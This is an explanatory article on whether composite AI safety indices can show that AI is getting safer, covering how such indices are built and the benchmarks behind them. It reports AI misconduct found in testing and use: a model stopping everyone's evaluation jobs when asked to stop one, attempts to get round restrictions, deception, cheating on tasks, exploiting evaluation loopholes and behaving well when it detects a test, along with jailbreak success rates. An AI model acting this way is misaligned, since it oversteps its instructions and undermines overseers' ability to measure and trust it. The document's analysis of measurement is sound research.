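# Can a single index track whether AI is getting safer?

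## What it means for AI to get safer, and what an index is

An AI safety index is a published score that summarises evidence about the risks of artificial intelligence. It can be a number, a letter grade or a probability, and it can describe one model, one company or the whole field. An organisation gathers several measurements, such as how often a chatbot refuses to help with a crime and whether its developer has a written plan for dangerous models, then converts them to a common scale and combines them by a rule. Some publishers update the score once or twice a year, and readers compare the new score with the old one to judge whether AI is getting safer or more dangerous.

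Statisticians were building such scores to compare countries on innovation, competitiveness or sustainability before anyone applied them to AI. A 2006 review listed more than 160 of them, according to the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The handbook is the standard manual for building these scores, produced by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

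People have good reasons to want one number for AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, keeps a database of more than 1,600 risks drawn from more than 65 frameworks and papers. It also runs separate projects on incidents, company responses and legislation, because "no single dataset captures all of this". Few ministers or voters will read all that. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed. A reliable trend line would help them decide by showing whether the danger grows while they wait. The OECD defends composite scores on similar grounds, as easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators, but concedes that users misread them "easily and often" because they cannot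 see how the scores were made.

### Five meanings of "safer"

People who say that AI is getting safer may be talking about developers' practices, models' behaviour in tests, models' dangerous capabilities, harm that has happened, or expected future harm.

Practices are what a company does about risk, such as testing models before release, publishing a safety plan, or protecting whistleblowers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine companies largely on such practices. Practices are fairly easy to observe because many leave public documents, but they are far removed from actual harm. Some can also improve while others get worse. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that several leading companies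 had issued fuller frameworks, but that four of them had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if a model came close to a danger threshold.

Evaluators measure a model's behaviour in tests by counting how often it helps with a harmful request, deceives its user or gives way to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index based only on this kind of safety, which it treats as refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Behaviour in tests can improve a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the more resistant one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The institute's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

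A model's dangerous capabilities are the harmful things it can do, even if its developer forbids them and the model isn't inclined to do them. The UK AI Security Institute found that these capabilities were growing. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Success rates on its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These results measure capability rather than behaviour, and the institute saw no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

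Harm that has happened is the only one of the five that consists of consequences. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field. But such a count includes only past events, so it doesn't reflect the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred, however likely it has become.

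Expected future harm is the probability of each possible outcome times its severity, added up over all outcomes. It is probably what most people care about, but nobody can observe it. Estimates of it also change for reasons unrelated to changes in the technology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low", even though the model had done somewhat better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the company's automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic attributed the higher rating to its greater uncertainty after incidents in earlier cybersecurity tests came to light.

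One release from the same year shows how far these meanings can diverge. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited set of outside users. Attempts to misuse the model in adversarial tests succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. Practices improved too, at least nominally, as the company introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before most staff could use the model as an agent on internal systems. However, the tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which was found only in later monitored use. Capabilities rose steeply, above all in cybersecurity. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job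 that other people were running.

Anthropic's overall judgement was that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model and also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* singled this out as one of the most important statements in Anthropic's document. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because the guide's skill lets them attempt harder climbs. A more capable system does more damage when it errs, and it chooses methods that an ordinary user finds harder to follow. People also come to trust it, so they give it more autonomy and watch it less. A safety index based on tested behaviour would have improved with this release, and one based on expected harm would have worsened, without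 an error in either.

### Per model, per use and in total

Each of these meanings also needs a unit. A rough formula helps:

total expected harm = N × p × s

N is exposure, the number of uses over which harm can occur. p is the probability that a single use leads to a harmful event, and s is the average severity of such an event.

Comparing two models on the same tasks shows which does worse. This mostly measures p, the probability of failure per use, under conditions the tester picked. Harm per use in the real world is p × s, where s is the severity of a failure, but there people choose the tasks and tend to give harder ones to better models. Total harm also depends on N, the number of uses.

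The figures for Mythos Preview show why it matters whether an index counts harm per use or in total. Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses in monitored internal use. Over a hundred million responses, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 attempts. If a successor halved the rate but people used it four times as much, the number of attempts would double, even though each use would be less likely to go wrong. Harm per use can also rise if failures become rarer but more severe. Anthropic described reckless actions by Mythos Preview as uniquely rare but tending to have more dramatic consequences than those of weaker models. If the probability of a harmful action halves and its severity triples, expected harm per use rises by 50%.

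The incident figures have the same problem. The count in the AI Incident Database rose by about 55% between 2024 and 2025. If AI use grew faster than that, incidents per use fell even though the total rose. This is quite possible, given that Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more, but we can't tell from the count alone.

Deliberate misuse further complicates adding up the risk from different models, because attackers can choose which model to use. The UK AI Security Institute found that the strength of safeguards varied a good deal between models. If the best-defended models improve but one capable model stays easy to jailbreak, the average improves, yet attackers may be able to do almost as much harm as before. Scores for individual models can still help someone choose a chatbot, but a government that wants to know whether AI is getting safer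 for its population needs to know the total risk from all the models in use.

### From indicators to an index

Safety is a construct: something that a measure aims at but that nobody can observe directly. An indicator is a single measured quantity, such as a jailbreak success rate. A composite index is one number calculated from several indicators by a stated rule. (The OECD authors say "composite indicator" for the same thing, and they add that the combination should rest on an underlying model of the construct.) In general form:

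index at time t = f(w₁·x₁(t), w₂·x₂(t), …, wₙ·xₙ(t))

Each x is an indicator's value at time t, converted to a common scale. Each w is the weight that multiplies that value. The function f combines the weighted values, most often by adding them.

Suppose a hypothetical index has two indicators, each scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Over a year, the score for resistance to jailbreaks rises from 40 to 80, while the score for how far models are from being able to carry out a serious cyberattack falls from 70 to 40.

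| Rule | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | 55 | 60 |
| Sum, more weight on capability (0.3 and 0.7) | 61 | 52 |
| The lower of the two scores, no weights | 40 | 40 |

The same data show AI getting safer, getting more dangerous or standing still, depending on the weights and on f. Both sums let a gain in one area make up for a loss in another, while the lowest-score rule does not. No calculation can determine which treatment is right for AI, so someone has to decide whether better refusals compensate for greater offensive skill.

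That decision is one of seven that the builder of an index must make. The OECD manual divides construction into ten steps, which correspond roughly to the seven decisions as follows.

| Choice | What the builder of an AI index has to settle | Steps in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Which meaning of "safer", and per model, per use or in total | 1. Theoretical framework |
| Indicators | Which measurements to include, and how to treat gaps and overlaps | 2. Data selection; 3. Imputation of missing data; 4. Multivariate analysis |
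| Scale | How to put a percentage, a count and a grade into common units | 5. Normalisation |
| Weights | How much each indicator counts | 6. Weighting and aggregation |
| Combining rule | Whether good values can make up for bad ones | 6. Weighting and aggregation |
| Comparison over time | What stays fixed from one edition to the next | None |
| Testing | Whether the result survives other reasonable choices and agrees with other evidence | 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis; 8. Back to the data; 9. Links to other indicators |

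The tenth step is presentation. Several of the manual's warnings were written for country indices but apply to AI with little change. Its section on the theoretical framework opens with "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and it advises builders to start from what is desirable to measure rather than from the indicators they happen to have. The manual also objects to mixing inputs with outputs. It says an index of innovation performance should count new products and leave out research spending, or else report new products per unit of spending. For AI safety, safety frameworks and red-team exercises are inputs, and harm avoided is the output. The manual also recommends scaling indicators by size so that large and small countries are comparable. For AI, the natural measure of size is exposure.

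Missing data can bias an index of AI safety. According to the OECD's Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators, gaps do little damage when they fall at random, but they bias a result when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, as when rich households decline to state their income. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while few report on benchmarks for responsible AI. If developers with poor safety results are more likely to withhold them, an index that skips the blanks or fills them with an average will make the field look safer than it is. The handbook notes that no statistical test can show whether data are missing for this reason.

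### A ranking and a trend

A ranking compares companies or models at one date, while a trend compares the same thing at two dates and so depends much more on the measurement method staying constant. If testers discover a new jailbreak technique that raises every model's failure rate by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but the index for the field drops even though no model has changed.

Changes in rank are not trends in safety, because a company's rank also depends on how other companies score. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's grade rose from D to D+, but it would have come fourth even with a D, since every company behind it now has a D- or worse. Grades are better evidence of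 a trend than ranks. Of the eight companies in both editions, one received a higher grade, four received lower grades and three stayed the same. Comparing grades still assumes that the reviewers, who set their own weights, applied the same standard both times.

A claim about a trend therefore needs the construct, indicators, scale, weights and combining rule to stay the same, or a way to correct for whatever changed. It also needs the same set of subjects. The French company Mistral entered the index in July with the lowest score, 0.33. The average of the companies' scores is 1.39 without Mistral and 1.27 with it, so adding Mistral lowers the average without any change in a company's conduct.

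The OECD manual gives limited guidance on comparing scores from different dates. It lists the assessment of progress over time among the advantages of composite indicators, but it omits the time index from most of its formulas and names the time dimension as a subject for future editions. AI adds a difficulty that country statistics do not have. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An index can therefore measure something different at a later date even if its questions and weights stay the same.

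## The AI safety indices that exist and the trends they report

Most published AI safety scores measure either what companies do or how models behave in tests. The Future of Life Institute and the research non-profit SaferAI grade companies' practices. Anthropic and the non-profit Center for AI Safety score models' behaviour, while the Chinese organisation Concordia AI combines behaviour and dangerous capability in a risk index. These scores show conflicting trends. The leading companies' grades have barely moved since December 2025, and most other companies' grades have fallen. Anthropic's test scores for its own models have improved, and Concordia's risk index has risen steeply.

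### Grading companies' practices

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): whether the company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities and lets independent experts test them before release.
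- **Current harms** (9): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, the company's record of incidents and its military work.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of its published plan for managing extreme risks.
- **Existential safety** (4): its strategy and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): its legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
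- **Information sharing** (10): openness about models and risks, participation in voluntary codes, and its stance on safety legislation.

Seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The letters convert to numbers on the American school scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and the institute then averages twice:

domain score = mean of the reviewers' grades in that domain

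overall score = mean of the six domain scores

Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may base the grade for current harms mainly on the incident record and another mainly on the benchmarks. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can read the evidence but can't recalculate the result.

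| Company | Score, Dec 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
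| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven scored lower in July than in December, and only Meta scored higher. Scores at the top barely changed, although some of Anthropic's domain grades rose while others fell, leaving its total almost the same. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+ and lowered its scorecard grade to a C, though the body of the same document still gives it a C+. The big drops were among lower-ranked companies, with xAI losing 0.52 points and DeepSeek 0.55. xAI answered the survey for the December edition but not for the July one, so missing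 evidence may explain some of its drop.

Companies' grades for safety practices don't always match their grades for current harms. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai fail on risk assessment but get a C- for current harms, where Alibaba's models did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers had expected. Meta gets a C- for its written framework but a D- for current harms, where one reviewer pointed to its record on children's safety.

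Existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three scored above the rest only for their research and support of outside researchers. No company had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, which measures how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. Five companies have published safety frameworks, but these rarely set numerical thresholds. The other four have no framework, though some earned a little credit for signing general safety commitments.

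None of the 37 indicators measures how dangerous a company's models are. The institute checks whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, but the level of capability those tests find is not a separate input to the formula. Reviewers may consider it when choosing a grade. If they don't, a company whose practices stay the same while its models become far more capable can keep its score, even if expected harm rises.

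Reviewers can also interpret gaps in the evidence differently. When assessing whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The institute can't verify companies' official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful. It also acknowledges that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate current harm.

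Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and it argues that customers can add the safety controls their situation requires. The objection is partly valid for an indicator such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by the user), since a developer has little control over a model that others run themselves. It doesn't apply to Mistral's lack of a published safety framework, since an open-weight developer could write one as easily as any other.

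SaferAI examines such frameworks in more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and who is responsible. Each framework's total is a weighted sum:

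framework score = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w₆₅·s₆₅

Here s is the percentage that a framework earns on a criterion, and w is the criterion's share of the total. The best framework earned 34% of the available points, the worst 8% and the median 18%.

The weights are nested, so a criterion's share of the total is the product of the weights at each level. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a scoring sheet for five companies that appears to use an older version of SaferAI's scheme. Risk identification made up 25% of the total, classifying known risks made up 40% of risk identification, and covering the risks described in the literature made up half of the classification score. Covering those risks therefore counted for 5% of the total (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50). The expertise of the internal team that searches for unknown hazards was one level deeper and counted for about 1% (0.25 × 0.20 × 0.70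 × 0.30).

A high score in one part of a category could offset low scores in the others. Meta scored highest of the five on risk identification, at 33%, although it earned only 13% for classifying known risks and 0% for searching for unknown ones. Nearly all its points came from the remaining part of the category.

Explicit weights make this kind of score easier to check than a panel's grades, because anyone can read the frameworks and dispute a particular mark. But the score measures what companies have promised. A company can raise it by rewriting a document, and the score won't fall if the company then ignores what it wrote. SaferAI's work and the Future of Life Institute's index also aren't fully independent evidence. The institute's reviewers do their own grading, but they use SaferAI's indicators and draw on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain.

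### Scoring models' behaviour in tests

The Center for AI Safety tests the models themselves. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, introduced a dashboard with a Risk Index, the unweighted average of six tests. The index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model is for biology questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends |
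| Agent Red Teaming | How well it withstands jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | How far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy on hard academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes it give answers it knows to be false |
| Machiavelli | Whether it plans, exploits and deceives in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | How likely it is to take intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

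The formula is as simple as a composite index can be:

Risk Index = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆) / 6

An improvement of 30 points on any one test lowers the index by 5 points. A model that becomes less overconfident about exam questions can therefore improve its score as much as one that becomes harder to jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety runs the tests itself on every model, so the scores are at least comparable between companies, unlike results that developers choose and publish themselves.

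When the dashboard launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a week earlier, came ninth, even though it led on nearly all the general capability benchmarks. These scores are a year and several model generations old, but they show that newer models were not uniformly safer, so whether the index suggested progress depended on which company's latest model one looked at.

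The Center for AI Safety leaves capabilities out of the Risk Index and ranks them separately, so two models with the same tendency to deceive get the same score even if one can do much more damage by deceiving.

In its system cards, Anthropic reports a composite score for misaligned behaviour in its own models, based on an automated audit. One AI model acts as an investigator, staging conversations and tasks, often with invented users and tools, to elicit misconduct from the model under test. A second model reads the transcripts and rates them for various kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving a user or cooperating with misuse. The composite summarises these ratings, and lower is better. Automation lets Anthropic examine far more situations than its staff could read through, but the score depends on which situations the investigator creates and what misconduct the second model detects.

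The trend looks favourable. Anthropic's internal audit found Claude Opus 4.5 measurably safer than earlier models, as the Center for AI Safety noted, and the Risk Index showed a similar result. In 2026 Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better on the automated audit than Mythos 5. Such comparisons are valid only if both models went through the same version of the audit. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.5 could detect when it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may score well without being safer in ordinary use.

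Anthropic does not treat the audit score as its estimate of risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company bases its judgement of the danger from misaligned models on eight claims, which it states in words. One claim is that severe misalignment that shows up across all contexts, and that Anthropic has failed to discover, is very unlikely. The company offers four grounds for it:

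- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training processes behind the models in question
- its alignment assessment, the group of tests to which the automated audit belongs

The audit thus supports only part of one argument for one claim. Other claims concern what would happen if the tests missed something. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from a hidden misalignment of this pervasive kind. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), highlighted the report's concerns rather than its favourable scores.

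### Combining capability with safeguards

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform comes closest to including both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. It covers models from 15 developers and publishes a separate Risk Index for each of four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each index combines a Capability Score, based on tests of what a model can do, with a Safety Score, based on tests of how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest. The Risk Index rises with the Capability Score and falls as the Safety Score improves.

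Concordia did not include the formula for joining the two scores in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its summary of the first report. The formula matters a great deal. Suppose that a hypothetical model scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety, and that its successor scores 80 and 75. Two simple rules give different trends:

| Rule | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
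| capability × (1 − safety/100) | 20 | 20 |
| capability − safety | −10 | 5 |

The successor is no riskier under the multiplying rule but clearly riskier under the subtracting rule. Concordia may use a different rule, but a reader who knows both scores still can't predict the index without knowing how Concordia combines them.

In Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the cumulative maximum of the Risk Index rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

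A cumulative maximum is the highest value any model has reached so far, so it can never fall. If every developer made its next model much safer, the line would stay flat. This measure suits misuse, because attackers can pick the worst model still available, but it would overstate the danger if a developer withdrew or repaired that model. The 50% rise reflects the highest-scoring model and is little evidence about the typical one.

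The results for families of related models were less uniform. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stable, low Risk Indices in all four domains. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined in the three misuse domains. A single industry-wide maximum would have concealed these declines. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok models, and the biological-risk index rose steeply for the Hunyuan family.

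Growing capability seems to account for much of the rise. The top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 within a year, and the top score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 25 to 40. Four models outperformed human experts at finding faults in biological laboratory protocols. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

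Safeguards differed widely. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts, while 35% of them refused fewer than 20%. A test with 31 jailbreak methods gave only 40% of models a score above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families stayed above that level consistently. Concordia used MASK, the same honesty test as the Center for AI Safety, as an early warning sign for loss of control. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. (Concordia counts a higher MASK score as better, the opposite of the direction in the Center for AI Safety's index.)

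In May 2026 Concordia AI published its first-quarter report under a headline about risk trends "splitting apart". Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The improvement in safeguards fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best-protected models had become much harder to jailbreak. Refusing a criminal's request and keeping an autonomous model under control are different problems, and progress on one need not help with the other. Because Concordia publishes an index for each domain, it could report the split without deciding whether the gain outweighed the lack of progress.

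On 19 July 2026 Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Models in 2026 are much more capable, so a large increase is plausible. But the announcement came only a few weeks after the version change, and new tests, a new scale or a new formula could also raise the numbers.

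A change of scale alone can turn a modest rise into a severalfold one. Suppose a model scores 60 and its successor scores 80, an increase of a third. If the publisher counts only points above a danger threshold of 50, the same two models score 10 and 30, and the index has tripled. This example doesn't imply that Concordia inflated its results, and a scale that starts at a danger threshold may even be better than one that starts at zero. To find out how much of the August rise came from the new version, someone would have to run the older models through version 2.0 and compare them with the newer ones. Without that comparison, the severalfold rise is weak evidence of how much AI has changed, though the separate capability results still suggest that its direction is right.

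DeepSeek, one of the developers Concordia AI tracks, also commissioned Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no power to review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. These terms reduce the conflict of interest, but if Concordia hopes for further commissions, it still has some reason to avoid offending a client.

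### What the scores measure and where they point

Some trackers publish results benchmark by benchmark instead of combining them. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past the chemical weapons safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For Gemini 4 Neon, it also reported a 6.2% chance for biological weapons and cheating in 8% of runs on ordinary tasks. Readers can see exactly what improved from one model to the next, but must decide for themselves how much each result matters. Other publishers track a probability of catastrophe instead of indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), for example, does this every week with forecasts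 by AI models.

The five composites above use scales that run in different directions, so a falling score means improvement in some and worsening in others.

| Index | Meaning of "safer" | A higher score means | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Mostly practices, with some behaviour in tests and past harm | Safer | Nearly flat for the top three companies from December 2025 to July 2026; Meta up, the other four down |
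| SaferAI, framework scores | Practices, as written commitments | Safer | Low scores, from 8% to 34%; no comparable series yet |
| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Behaviour in tests | More dangerous | Mixed in late 2025: one new model ranked first, another ninth |
| Anthropic, misaligned-behaviour score | Behaviour in tests, for one company's models | More dangerous | Improving, most recently from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 |
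| Concordia AI, Risk Index | Dangerous capabilities combined with behaviour in tests | More dangerous | Up 17% to 50% in the first report; up severalfold in August 2026, after a change of version |

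## Whether the indicators measure safety

An index can track safety only as well as its indicators measure it. A benchmark (a set of test tasks with a scoring rule) can have "safety" in its name and still mostly measure something else, such as how much a model knows. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits such as personality.

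A test of resistance to jailbreaks should cover the attacks people actually use, not just a list of old prompts (content validity). Models that do well on it should also do well on other jailbreak tests (convergent validity). Its scores should not change when a model only gets better at mathematics (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces convergent and discriminant validity to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl.

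### What the benchmarks cover

Nobody can check whether a benchmark covers its construct unless its builders have defined that construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often builders do this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and used a keyword search to cut them to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed in detail 445 papers that introduced a new language-model benchmark.

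About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. "Harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks, is one of the contested terms. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53% came with any evidence that they were valid. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell a real difference from noise.

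These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is full agreement). The review by Bean and colleagues also covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8% of them concern alignment.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for risks their builders already knew about, such as jailbreaks from a fixed list of prompts. Only two test for failures nobody had foreseen. An index built from such benchmarks can improve while a new kind of failure goes unnoticed, much as Anthropic's tests missed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview.

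About 68% of the safety benchmarks use a single exchange with the model, although people often have long conversations with AI systems or use them as agents. Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy of a proxy" because a set of prompts stands in for safety and a numerical score stands in for the model's answers. Halving a toxicity score, for instance, may not halve the harm to users.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

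Discriminant validity matters most for a trend, because AI models become more capable every year. If a safety indicator also measures capability, it will improve every year even if nobody works on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was happening. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later launched the Risk Index.

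They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged them in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, gives each model a capability score:

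capability score = v₁·z₁ + v₂·z₂ + … + v₁₂·z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each v is the weight from the analysis. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models. A model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others, so one number could represent most of the differences between models.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and again by their score on each safety benchmark, with every benchmark turned so that higher meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is:

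ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low.

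| Area | Correlation between safety score and capability |
|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 0.79; Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Ethics | Knowledge of moral norms 0.82; conduct in text games −0.50; avoiding sycophancy −0.67 |
| Bias | Three tests from −0.37 to 0.33; unambiguous questions from the BBQ benchmark 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Oversight of more capable systems | GPQA 0.78; QuALITY 0.89 |
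| Calibration (correlation with exam accuracy) | RMS calibration error 0.20; Brier score 0.96 |
| Older tests with misleading or altered text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Biological −0.88; chemical −0.81; cyber −0.86 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. On others, scores got worse as models became more capable. The stronger models were more likely to agree with whatever the user believed, and they contained much more information that could help someone make a weapon.

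Stronger models were better at recognising what is morally wrong, but they did not behave better in the text games, even though both benchmarks concern morality. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability while tests of behaviour measure something else, but they warn against relying on that distinction without checking each benchmark's correlation with capability.

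The two calibration measures show how the choice of formula can decide the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p·(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first part is calibration error. The second part shrinks as the model becomes very accurate, whether or not its calibration improves. RMS (root mean square) calibration error is the square root of the first part alone, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20.

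An index's trend therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks its builder picks. Suppose an index averages ten indicators, and a new generation of models gains 20 points on five of them purely through greater capability. If the other five don't change, the index rises by 10 points. A builder who had chosen sycophancy, jailbreaks and weapons knowledge instead might have reported a decline for the same models. Ren and colleagues compared different models rather than following one developer over time. But correlations with the computing power used in training were similar on most benchmarks, and developers have used more of it from year to year.

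A reader who only wants to know whether AI is getting safer could reasonably say that the cause of a gain doesn't matter. If a model gives fewer wrong drug doses because it knows more medicine, fewer patients come to harm. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Their main concern is where safety researchers should spend their time, and they would prefer work on problems that making models larger won't solve.

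An index of safety should count a gain in reliability even if it came from greater capability. But greater capability also makes models more useful to people who want to do harm. An index that includes truthfulness but leaves out dangerous knowledge counts the benefit of more capable models without the added risk of misuse.

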